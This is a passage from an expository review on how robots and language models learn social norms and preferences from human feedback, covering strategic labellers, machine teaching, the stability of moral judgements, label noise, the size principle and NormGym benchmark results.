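This requires the extra assumption that the robot can set each feature independently of the others, so that the achievable combinations fill a box. The best behaviour then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of its median weight, and a labeller gains nothing on one feature by lying about another. The assumption fails for Ann and Ben if their evening has a fixed length, because more sport leaves less time for music. It also seems doubtful for language models, because a more detailed answer is usually longer.

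Even inside the box, honest labelling is only approximately optimal. If labellers could state their weights directly, no lie would help. But with a finite number of comparisons, estimation errors can shift a median in ways that a labeller could exploit. The most she can gain is of order κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features and κ measures how poorly her comparisons cover the behaviours the robot might end up with, including bad ones that a lie could steer it towards. More labels per person therefore reduce both the error and the possible gain from lying.

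The shortfall in average reward is of order

√(d/k) + κ·k·√(d/n)

where κ now concerns only the best behaviour. The first term is the gap between the median labeller and the average one, and it shrinks as labellers join. The second is the error in estimating people's weights. It shrinks as each labeller gives more labels, but it grows with the number of labellers. Here is what the formula gives for 100,000 labels in total, with d = 8 and with κ and the unknown constants set to 1.

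| Labellers | Labels each | Median versus average | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.40 | 3.16 | 3.56 |
| 200 | 500 | 0.20 | 25.3 | 25.5 |

Under this formula, about ten labellers is best, whereas the design effect favoured hiring hundreds. Some of the conflict may come from the proof. The factor k stays in the bound even when all the labellers have identical values, although extra people should do no harm in that case. The paper's lower limit on the error of any method does not contain k.

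A more serious weakness of the √(d/k) term is that its proof assumes the median approaches the average as labellers are added. This is true when opinions are spread symmetrically, but not when they are lopsided. In the joke example, the median user gains 1 point but the average user loses 3.4, and adding more labellers would not close that gap. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration by disregarding how strongly people feel, so it also disregards how badly people are hurt when they report it truthfully.

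### Paying for honesty, in money or influence

Economists usually deal with misreporting by charging for it. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes everyone else. Ann's lie about music would lose Ben a point, so she would pay 1 to gain 0.5. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts the idea to preference feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older "peer prediction" schemes, which use payments to draw out honest opinions when nobody can observe a correct answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard payments as often impractical, and a care home, for example, could hardly charge residents for their complaints.

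Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the currency instead. In each round, every labeller states a probability that one answer is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average. Later it finds out which answer customers preferred and updates each labeller's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

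Under this rule, exaggerating reduces a labeller's expected influence. A labeller who thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer answer A expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 70%, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. With five labellers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.12. At that rate, an honest labeller ends up with about three times the weight of one who always exaggerates this much. Hao and Duan prove that honesty maximises a labeller's expected influence. They also prove that the system's total extra error, compared with always trusting the most accurate labeller, grows only as √T over T rounds. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 therefore cuts the extra error per round by a factor of ten. With a plain average or a median, the extra error per round does not approach zero, however many rounds there are.

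The median prevented lies about the volume but fails here because the labellers want something different. Kleine Buening and colleagues' labellers care about what the system ends up doing, whereas Hao and Duan's want it to adopt their own answer. So under a median, Hao and Duan's labellers do best by converging on a common guess, whatever they really think. A guarantee of honesty therefore depends on knowing what labellers want.

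Hao and Duan's method also assumes that each question has a true answer, which the system eventually sees. Suppose 60% of customers prefer the joke. A labeller who always prefers it has an average squared error of 0.4, and one who never does has an error of 0.6, so the second loses influence for honestly reporting a minority view. If she realised this, she would report what customers will probably say instead of her own opinion. The method is better at finding people who can predict a majority than at learning what different people value.

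*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) extends the approach to crowd workers who may want payment as well as influence, again with extra error that grows as √T. *Users as Annotators* (2025) avoids waiting for a true answer. It asks users to compare responses from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's responses. This should catch people who click at random, but it could also discount someone with a good reason to prefer the weaker model's answers.

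Neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor Hao and Duan try to estimate how often labellers lie strategically. Hao and Duan drew the labellers' preferences and the true preferences at random in their simulations.

### What a good teacher saves

Someone who wants to corrupt a spam filter can send it emails chosen to shift its threshold. A helpful teacher chooses examples in much the same way, but to teach a better rule. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) treats both as the problem of finding the smallest set of examples from which a given learner will acquire a given rule. For a learner that keeps every rule consistent with its examples, a rule's teaching dimension is the size of the smallest set that leaves only that rule.

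Suppose the residents tolerate any television volume up to some limit on a dial from 0 to 100. The robot knows that the norm has this form but doesn't know the limit. If every setting is equally likely to come up, the number of examples the robot needs depends on who chooses them.

| Who chooses the examples | For 1% error | For 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random, 95% confidence) | about 370 | about 3,700 |
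| The learner | 7 | 10 |
| A teacher who knows the limit | 2 | 2 |

Random examples locate the limit well enough once at least one has landed in the 1% of the dial just below it and one in the 1% just above. The chance that n examples all miss a given 1% is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that they miss either region is at most twice that, which falls below 5% at about 370 examples. A robot that asks its own questions can test the middle of the remaining range each time, which narrows it to less than 1% of the dial in seven questions. A teacher can give just two examples, saying that 37 is fine and 38 is too loud. The limit could still be anywhere between them, but the teacher can choose examples as close together as she likes.

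Teaching also works well for conjunctions. The finite-class bound was about 720 random examples for a conjunction over thirty features. For the earlier rule about changing the channel, which has three conditions, a teacher needs only five examples. Two permitted cases that meet all three conditions and differ in all 27 other features show that those features don't matter. Three forbidden cases, each breaking a single condition, show that all three conditions are required. But if the robot must be able to learn any possible rule, even a perfect teacher has to label all 1.07 billion situations.

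These savings require a teacher who knows how the learner learns. Suppose the robot is estimating how much a resident values some activity, and uses ridge regression, which pulls the estimate towards zero so that the robot doesn't overreact to a single answer. With a typical setting, an honest score of 2 for one hour would lead the robot to learn a value of 1, so to teach it 2 the resident has to say 4. If she is wrong about the robot and it doesn't shrink its estimate, it learns 4. Helpful teachers may therefore exaggerate too, and a system that penalises exaggeration may penalise them. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) works out how many examples a teacher needs for learners of this sort, including logistic regression, the method that fits linear reward models.

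### Praise as a message

People do not usually know how a robot learns, so their assumptions about it are what matter in practice. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compare two possibilities. A trainer may treat rewards as incentives that the learner will try to collect, or as messages about what the trainer wants.

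The difference shows up when a task has several steps. Suppose a dog's owner gives it a biscuit for every step it takes towards the house. A dog that reads the biscuits as messages learns to go home, but one that wants biscuits learns to walk back and forth for ever. An owner who thought in terms of incentives would close this loophole by penalising each step back as much as each step forward was rewarded, as potential shaping does.

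Ho and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. Each of 24 dogs took one step, and the trainer responded on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. Of 39 people, 36 gave feedback that a treat-seeking dog could have exploited by going in circles. This was true even using the trainers' own judgements of which mixtures of treats and punishments a dog would accept. When other participants trained a single dog that kept improving, their rewards for the intermediate steps shrank, but they were still giving some after a week of perfect performance. By then, the one loop that the experiment tested no longer gave the dog a clear net reward.

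In three further experiments, each with 180 people, the dogs (or, in one experiment, children) were programs that learned from the feedback. People could teach the whole task to programs that treated feedback as evidence of what the trainer wanted. Programs that tried to maximise their reward mostly learned to stay on the path but often failed to go into the house. In simulations, every program learned the task from a fixed schedule of rewards and punishments without a loophole, so the task was possible. But the human trainers didn't cut back their rewards when a program exploited them.

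Even if a learner treats feedback as a message, it still has to work out what the message means. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct steps. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, as if to say that being there was allowed. The same reward can therefore mean "this is what you should do" or "this is permitted", which are very different lessons for a robot learning norms.

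The meaning also depends on what the learner has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a dog that behaved badly, tolerably or well in its first two attempts. On the third attempt, every dog took the same tolerable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, its opening step earned an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been tolerable and −10.8 if it had been good. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people are roughly reporting

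feedback = value of this action − value of what the learner usually does

which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. The fit is loose. By this formula, a dog that repeats its usual tolerable route should get zero, but people punished it.

A learner that expects a fixed score for each action can fail badly with feedback like this. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats feedback as the action's value. They gave it a rapid series of rewards for staying still in front of a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for staying still, and it then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the robot's estimate of how good staying still was. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an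 advantage, so any reward makes the action more likely. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, though the trainer was one of the paper's authors. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) later proved that a variant of COACH converges when feedback takes this form.

Developers who reuse old ratings face the same problem on a larger scale. An answer that delighted users of a weak chatbot might disappoint users of a strong one, even if what they value hasn't changed. The methods for drifting preferences would treat this as drift and discard or discount the old data. Comparisons avoid much of this problem because a labeller judges both answers against the same expectations.

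### Assuming a teacher who is not there

If people often teach, a robot could learn faster by assuming that they do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches someone walk home to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who is just going home is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who wants to teach the robot this always takes the grass.

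Now the person takes the pavement. A "literal" robot, which assumes that she is just going home, lowers its estimate that grass is allowed from 50% to 33%, and needs five such walks to reach 3%. A "pedagogic" robot, which assumes that she is teaching, concludes after one walk that the grass is forbidden. This saves four demonstrations if she is teaching, but if she is just going home and the grass is allowed, the robot has an even chance of reaching the wrong conclusion with complete confidence. The literal robot's mistake with a teacher is milder, because it only learns more slowly than it could.

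Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share a goal. A literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because a teacher is defined here as someone who acts to help it. No robot does better with a non-teacher than the literal robot, because it is designed for that case. So wrongly assuming that the person is teaching can never give a better result than wrongly assuming that they aren't.

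They then tested both robots on demonstrations by 60 people, which Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had collected for *Showing versus Doing*. Some participants just did a task on a grid of coloured tiles, while others knew that a learner would watch. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. The literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one, even with people who were trying to teach. One reason is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. In simulations, that mix of people lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. At 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

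The pedagogic robot did poorly even with a more accurate model of people. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and still be worse for inferring the goals behind it. This is compatible with Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's theorem, in which a better model of people lowers the upper bound on the error, because the actual error can still rise while staying below that bound.

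The literal robot does not read a message into what the person left out, but it still treats behaviour as evidence of what somebody wants, so none of this is an argument for learning like the dog that collects biscuits. Milli and Dragan suggest putting the effort into robots that people find easier to teach. Zhu, Singla and colleagues describe a version of this in which the learner explains what a good lesson looks like. A care robot that knows the volume norm is a limit, but not where the limit lies, could ask for the loudest setting that is fine and the quietest that is too loud. It would then get the two examples a teacher would choose, without having to guess whether the person was teaching.

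## Studies of people: how stable moral judgements are

Labellers who neither exaggerate nor teach may still contradict themselves. Asking the same person the same question again directly measures how often they do, but developers who collect feedback rarely do this. Researchers at Duke and Carnegie Mellon have done it with a moral choice about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

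### Who gets the kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, invited people to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons between two imaginary kidney patients. Eight features described each patient: child dependents, years of life a transplant would add, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, past drinking, violent crimes, obesity and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

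In the easiest of the six, one patient did better on seven features and the other on one, while in the hardest each did better on four. In one hard case, the first patient had two dependents, no convictions and nine years on the waiting list, and would gain ten years of life. The second had four dependents, two convictions and seven years on the list, and would gain fifteen.

For each repeated comparison, the researchers counted how often people gave an answer other than their most frequent one. The average ranged from 6% to 20%, and was higher for harder comparisons. People were less consistent if they took more features into account, and slightly less consistent if they took longer to answer. Haste is therefore a poor explanation for the inconsistency, at least among the people who stayed in the study.

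The results cover 404 of the 1,410 people who took part, or 29%. Of the 1,410, 1,227 passed every attention check, and 404 of those gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Only 132 completed all five. If careless people were more likely to leave, labellers in general may have less stable judgements than these 404 did.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) had earlier studied fewer people more intensively, in ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis covered 19 participants in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, and 86–88% of the time when participants disagreed with one another. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated comparison. On one of the contested comparisons, people took 13.7 seconds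 on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it.

The newer study has nearly eight times as many people as the larger of these two, and it measures how instability affects models trained on the answers. But each person answered each repeated comparison at most ten times, instead of twenty.

Both studies asked laypeople about imaginary patients, so their answers affected nobody. Transplant doctors might be steadier, or might waver over different things. People who finished all five of the newer sessions took about eight days, which is too short to tell us much about how views change over years. The restriction to kidneys may matter less, because *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found similar stability in judgements about sacrificing some people to save others and in answers to two general questionnaires about morality.

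### What unstable answers cost in data

Suppose that every change of answer is label noise, meaning that each answer has the same independent chance η of being the opposite of what the person thinks. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows what this does to a rule whose true error rate is R:

measured error = η + (1 − 2η)R

Noise at rate η adds the same amount to every rule's measured error and multiplies the gaps between rules by 1 − 2η. The best rule still has the lowest measured error, but by a smaller margin. The data needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so noise multiplies the amount needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.3 at 6% noise and 2.8 at 20%.

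*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) applies this multiplier to the ordinary PAC requirement. Ignoring constants, the 138 reactions for fifty candidate norms would rise to about 180 or 380. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same multiplier for direct preference optimisation when a known share of comparisons is reversed at random. They also reversed 40% of the labels in a set of 10,000 comparisons between film reviews, which gives a multiplier of 25. Their noise-corrected method still did as well as training on clean labels, so 10,000 comparisons must have been far more than this simple task needed.

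A factor of 2.8 is small compared with other losses. For example, correlation between one person's labels could reduce 100,000 labels to the equivalent of 990 independent ones. But 20% instability does not always mean that η is 20%.

Some studies report how often two answers to the same question differ. This happens when exactly one of the answers is a slip, so the disagreement rate is D = 2η(1 − η). With η at 20%, two answers differ 32% of the time. Conversely, if two answers differ 20% of the time, η is only about 11% and the multiplier is 1.7. (In terms of D, the multiplier is simply 1/(1 − 2D).)

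Keswani and colleagues' measure, the departure from a person's most frequent answer, is closer to η but tends to be too low, because slips help determine which answer is most frequent. Someone who decided every answer by coin toss would have an η of 50%, but over six answers they would depart from their own majority only 34% of the time on average. An average of 20% could therefore mean that everybody slips one time in five, or that nearly 60% of people answer at random and the rest always give the same answer. The multiplier is infinite for people who answer at random, since they have no preference on that question for the data to recover. The truth is probably between these two cases. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, individuals ranged from 50% to 100% stable on the contested comparisons.

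Developers who use a Bradley–Terry bound also risk counting the same noise twice. The bound already accounts for people wavering on close calls, because this is part of the Bradley–Terry model. People in both kidney studies did waver most when their fitted scores for the two patients were close. The extra multiplier is for other errors, such as clicking the wrong button.

Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer reduces noise, but it is usually a poor use of labels. At 20% noise, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time, which lowers the multiplier to 1.6. Each answer then takes three labels, so the total is 4.8 times the noiseless requirement, compared with 2.8 for asking new questions. Repeating a small share of the questions is still worthwhile, because nobody can estimate η without repeats.

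### Prediction errors

Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict people's choices. They split participants at the median on both the stability of their repeated answers and the agreement between models fitted to their different sessions. A neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 0.16 higher, on average, for people below the median on both measures than for people above it on both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's combined answers, the gap was 0.05.

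The paper summarises these gaps as "5-16%", but these are percentage points, and the relative difference can be much larger. When the networks learned from the first session alone, their fitted error on later answers started at about 14% for the steady group and 24% for the unsteady group, which is about three-quarters higher. The unsteady group's errors also tended to grow as the training data aged.

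Some of this gap would appear even if the models had learned everyone's views perfectly, because the test answers are as noisy as the training answers. A perfect model's measured error equals the noise rate η under Diochnos's formula, so perfect models of two groups with noise of 6% and 20% would differ by 14 points in measured error. Testing the models against each person's most frequent answer to the repeated comparisons would remove much of this effect.

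### Noise or a change of mind

The multiplier does not apply if people have reconsidered. A participant might favour patients with children for two sessions and then decide that having children should not count. After three sessions she has answered a repeated comparison four times the old way and twice the new way, so her majority answer is the one she has abandoned. A model fitted to all her answers will give children some intermediate weight, which was never her view. Every answer should be kept if the inconsistency is noise, but the old ones should be discounted if she has changed her mind, as in the window model of drift.

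Over a few weeks, most changes look more like noise than considered changes of mind, which ought to last at least a week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people about the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, 6–8 days apart. Boerstler and colleagues report that between 8% and 20% of participants switched between saying that someone should sacrifice some people to save others and saying that they should not. According to a summary on the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions, *How Stable Are Moral Judgments* (2022), changes between the first two rounds tended not to last into the third. Scores on tests of reflective and open-minded thinking did not predict who would change.

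Evidence from models fitted to separate sessions is harder to interpret. Boerstler and colleagues found that models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons. Simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error reached only 88–89% on the same test, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule exactly. More than half of the disagreement therefore comes from fitting the models, and random errors in people's answers could account for much of the rest.

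They also found that models of different people agreed on about 74% of comparisons, only slightly less than models of the same person. This comparison understates how consistent people are, because fitting error reduced agreement less between the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions.

Random slips at a constant rate should not make distant sessions differ more than neighbouring ones. In Keswani and colleagues' data, distant sessions did differ more, but the rank correlation between time gap and agreement was only −0.12. This suggests that people's judgements did change, though not much within a week or so. The participants with steadier answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or been tired. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone cannot show which, and recommend asking people for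 their reasons.

Boerstler and colleagues also raise the possibility that someone who thinks two patients have equal claims may choose differently on different days. Being forced to choose makes her answers look unstable even though her view hasn't changed.

### Slips that lean one way

The multiplier also assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency in two existing feedback datasets. In one, a labeller rated the same exchange three times, giving a chatbot's offer of help in reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to see what value the labeller could have been expressing.

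In the other dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent people tend to be more lenient, collecting more labels from the same mix of people gives a more precise estimate of a standard that the more consistent labellers would consider too lenient.

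This link may be partly an artefact of the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing people from any panel will also flip some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent labellers would produce a better reward model.

### Choosing questions for an unsteady person

How much query selection can reduce the number of questions needed depends on how reliably people answer. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this on simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons. They compared random questions with two selection methods. One method asked about the pair that the current model rated closest. The other, a Bayesian method, asked the question expected to reveal most about the person's preferences.

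| How the simulated person departs from the usual assumptions | Where choosing questions helped | Where it did no better than random, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences change once | Five features: the Bayesian method was often ahead again within 10–20 comparisons | Ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons |
| Decides by a short series of if–then rules, while the learner assumes a weighted sum | Many features, and then only slightly | Few features |
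| Gives weight to combinations of features | Few combinations | Many combinations |
| Uses features the learner cannot see | Few hidden features | Many hidden features |
| Makes errors mainly on close calls | The Bayesian method, even with a lot of noise | The closest-pair method with a lot of noise |
| Has weights that vary randomly from one question to the next | Almost nowhere | Nearly every level of noise tested |

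When a person's preferences change, questions chosen based on their earlier answers can do worse than random ones because those answers reflect views the person no longer holds. A late change is especially harmful because the learner has more outdated answers to overcome and fewer questions left.

The people in the kidney studies changed their answers most often on close calls, which resembles the fifth row and favours the Bayesian method. Those whose fitted weights changed between sessions may be closer to the last row, where choosing questions barely helps. Splitting participants at the median puts about half of them in the "unsteady" group on each measure however steady they are, so the group sizes do not show how common such people are. A developer could check which row a person resembles by repeating a few close and a few easy questions early on. If the person's answers change only on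 the close questions, choosing questions will probably save labels, but if they also change on the easy ones, random questions are safer.

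## Experiments: people and AI agents learning an unfamiliar rule

The people in the kidney studies reported views they already had, but a newcomer to the care home has to work out other people's rules, which may be unfamiliar. Psychologists have found that children and adults will infer an unfamiliar rule from one to four examples. Language models tested in 2026 often held on to a wrong rule despite seeing dozens of moves that contradicted it.

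### Rules from a single example

Three-year-olds need very little evidence to infer a norm. In the experiments in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), they saw an adult do something and concluded that it ought to be done that way, although the adult gave no sign that it was a norm. They objected when somebody else did it differently. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, gives an example of such a protest, aimed at a puppet that had failed to copy an adult: "No, it does not go like this!"

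The children inferred a norm from one example when none existed. A learner that treats whatever it sees as a rule will pick up real rules quickly, along with many false ones. The number of examples a child needs before enforcing a rule therefore measures how readily the child believes in rules, and is a poor measure of how often the child is right. Children can also pick up norms that do exist. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) found that brief exposure to a new setting was enough for children to infer its norms about benefiting others and change their own behaviour to match.

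Adults use examples of violations to infer what else a rule forbids. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, and a blog post about the paper, *Learning social rules* (2016), describes the task. People saw violations in which someone caused a certain outcome. They extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to failing to prevent an outcome. In the care home, a newcomer who had seen a visitor scolded for letting the cat out would expect a scolding for letting the dog out, but not for leaving open a door that somebody else had opened.

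In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that a single violation was enough to produce this pattern. They suggest that people learn to expect rules to concern actions, because most of the rules they have met do, rather than being born with that expectation. They call such a belief about rules in general an "overhypothesis". Heyes takes a similar view of norm learning as a whole. She argues that it depends on general-purpose learning combined with ways of thinking about rules that children acquire from the people around them, whereas many researchers attribute it to mental machinery that evolved specially for norms. If these accounts are right, most of the evidence behind a one-example inference comes from years of earlier experience with other rules. Counting only the one example leaves out that experience, just as counting only a language model's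 feedback data leaves out its pretraining.

### What four violations can show

Nichols and colleagues use the "size principle" from Bayesian statistics to explain how people judge a rule's scope. When several rules fit the evidence and one covers only some of the cases another covers, each example that fits the narrower rule makes it more probable relative to the broader one.

Suppose the robot is choosing between two norms. The broad one forbids parking a trolley in any of 40 places in the common room, and the narrow one forbids only the 10 places in front of the television. The robot then sees four people scolded, all of them in front of the television. If the narrow norm is the real one and each scolding is equally likely to happen at any forbidden place, the chance of those four particular places coming up is (1/10)⁴. Under the broad norm it is (1/40)⁴. The ratio is

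(1/10)⁴ / (1/40)⁴ = 4⁴ = 256

so the evidence favours the narrow norm by 256 to 1. A robot that started with no preference between the two should now be 99.6% sure of the narrow one. If it had started out thinking the broad norm a hundred times as likely, the narrow norm would be ahead by only 2.6 to 1.

The figure of 256 assumes strong sampling, meaning that the examples are drawn at random from the violations of the true rule. On that assumption, if the norm were broad, about three in four scoldings should have happened away from the television, so the absence of any there is evidence against a broad norm. But people may park trolleys only in front of the television, in which case all four scoldings would have happened there under either norm, and the ratio would be 1.

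Under "weak sampling", which the finite-class bound assumes, something other than the rule determines which cases the robot sees, and the rule determines only the verdict on each. Four scoldings for parking in front of the television are then consistent with both norms, but the robot can tell the norms apart once it sees a trolley parked by the window and nobody objects. If people park in all 40 places equally often, three in four cases are by the window or somewhere like it, and the chance that three cases in a row are all in front of the television is under 2%. Weak sampling can therefore distinguish the norms just as fast, provided that the robot learns from cases where nobody objects.

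The size principle must also be combined with the learner's prior beliefs. If the four scoldings all happened in different places, a norm that forbids only those four places is even smaller, and the same arithmetic favors it over the ten-place norm by about 39 to 1. The robot avoids adopting it only if it already believes that communities rarely enforce arbitrary lists of four places.

### How closely people follow the principle

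*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) tested the size principle on 480 adults. Participants saw an island with about a hundred inhabitants from two made-up groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers from one group, each with the words "This is against the rule." Nobody said whether ribbon-wearers in the other group were also breaking the rule. The experimenters varied the size of the violators' group from 20% to 100% of the islanders.

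The table compares people's answers with what the size principle implies. The third column assumes a learner who starts with no preference. The fourth assumes a learner who starts with a 29% belief in a narrow rule, because 29% of people exempted an outsider when the island had only one group and the sample could not favour either rule.

| Violators' group as a share of the island | Odds gained by the narrow rule | Belief in the narrow rule, from 50% | Belief in the narrow rule, from 29% | People who exempted the other group |
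|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 72% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 94% | 87% | 61% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 71% | 50% | 52% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 29% | 29% |

People's answers moved in the predicted direction but were more inclusive than an unbiased learner's would be, as Partington and colleagues also found with their own Bayesian model. A bias towards inclusive rules explains the 80% row well, but not the top two rows, where people responded far less to strong evidence than the principle requires. Carelessness explains some of this, since roughly one answer in ten failed to apply the rule even to another ribbon-wearer from the group in the video. Some participants may also have doubted that the four were a random sample. If the person who made the video had looked at only one group, the size of that group would be irrelevant.

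In a second study with 120 children, the seven- and eight-year-olds took account of group size, while the five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone, whichever group the violations came from. The three-year-olds in the single-action experiments also treated their invented norms as binding on everyone.

These results concern rules that somebody has already labelled as rules. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, doubts that they account for moral learning as a whole. He points out that people often wrong one another by failing to act, for example by not repaying a debt or forgetting a birthday. The size principle allows a learner to infer broad rules that cover such failures after seeing evidence for them, but it favours narrower rules by default. A care robot that had only seen people scolded for things they did might conclude that it is allowed to ignore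 a resident who has fallen. May also argues that adults revise their morals by noticing inconsistencies. Someone who accepts a gay daughter but condemns other gay couples may come to accept them all, without seeing any new examples of what society forbids.

### Learning by watching others comply

Simulated agents can use the Bayesian method more thoroughly than people do. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a small world in which agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory and a requirement that cleaners clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer started with 68 candidate norms and watched the experienced agents for 300 steps, during which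 no agent punished another.

The newcomer assumed that everyone else knew a common set of norms and mostly kept to them while pursuing their own interests. For each candidate norm, it predicted what the others would do if they followed that norm, and compared the prediction with what they did. If an agent walked past ripe apples it could easily have taken, that was evidence that a norm forbade taking them. Because the newcomer assumed that the norms were shared, it could combine evidence from all three agents without working out what each one believed.

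The newcomer learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned from sanctions by trial and error had needed millions. The exception was a rule that farmers must pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such rule existed.

The newcomer also came to believe in many norms that nobody was following. A quarter of the way through, it had found 25% of the real norms, and 47% of the norms it believed in were real. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, or about four of thirteen. Some of the false norms overlapped with true ones, such as the same cleaning rule with a different pollution threshold, because the program updated each candidate separately. Others came from coincidence. For example, the cleaners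 always kept river pollution at or below 55%, so the newcomer never saw anyone move when pollution was higher and inferred that moving was then forbidden.

This method is fast partly because the newcomer started with a good model of how the world worked and how other agents planned, could see everything, and had all five true norms on its list of 68. It also helped that the community shared the same norms, unlike the residents who want opposite things from the television.

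In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no established norms. Each learner tried out norms it thought might exist, and the others took its behavior as evidence that those norms did exist. The group ended up agreeing on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose (researchers call these "silly rules"). By the end these rules did exist, because all the agents had mistakenly come to believe in them and complied.

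### NormGym's fifty arbitrary norms

Human communities have many silly rules too, such as what to wear on one's head or how far to stand from a stranger, and people enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent harm. Li and colleagues made up fifty new silly rules for NormGym, a simulated world in which a newcomer has to learn one hidden norm at a time. Because the rules were new, they could not have been in any language model's training data.

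The norms fall into four families:

- Twelve access norms limit where anyone may go, such as "leave only by the left door".
- Eleven procedure norms limit how or when people act, such as "never move on three turns in a row".
- Sixteen coordination norms set the shape of a queue, which may have to bend, zigzag or form a staircase.
- Eleven allocation norms share out space, sometimes by the colour of people's shirts.

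The newcomer starts in a café drawn as a grid, along with scripted agents that have their own errands. It has to reach a counter, seat or other target and then leave. Breaking the norm is always physically possible, but the offender gets a red cross, visible to everyone for one step, and a penalty twice as large as the reward for reaching a goal. At least one scripted agent ignores the norm, so there are always violations to learn from.

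The learning phase lasts 200 steps. At each step, a language model chooses a move and writes down its current belief about the norm and how confident it is. Its final belief is then fixed, and it faces three new episodes in the café and three in a layout it has not seen, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues arranged these episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the model completes both parts of its errand without breaking the norm.

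| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout | Errand completed, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
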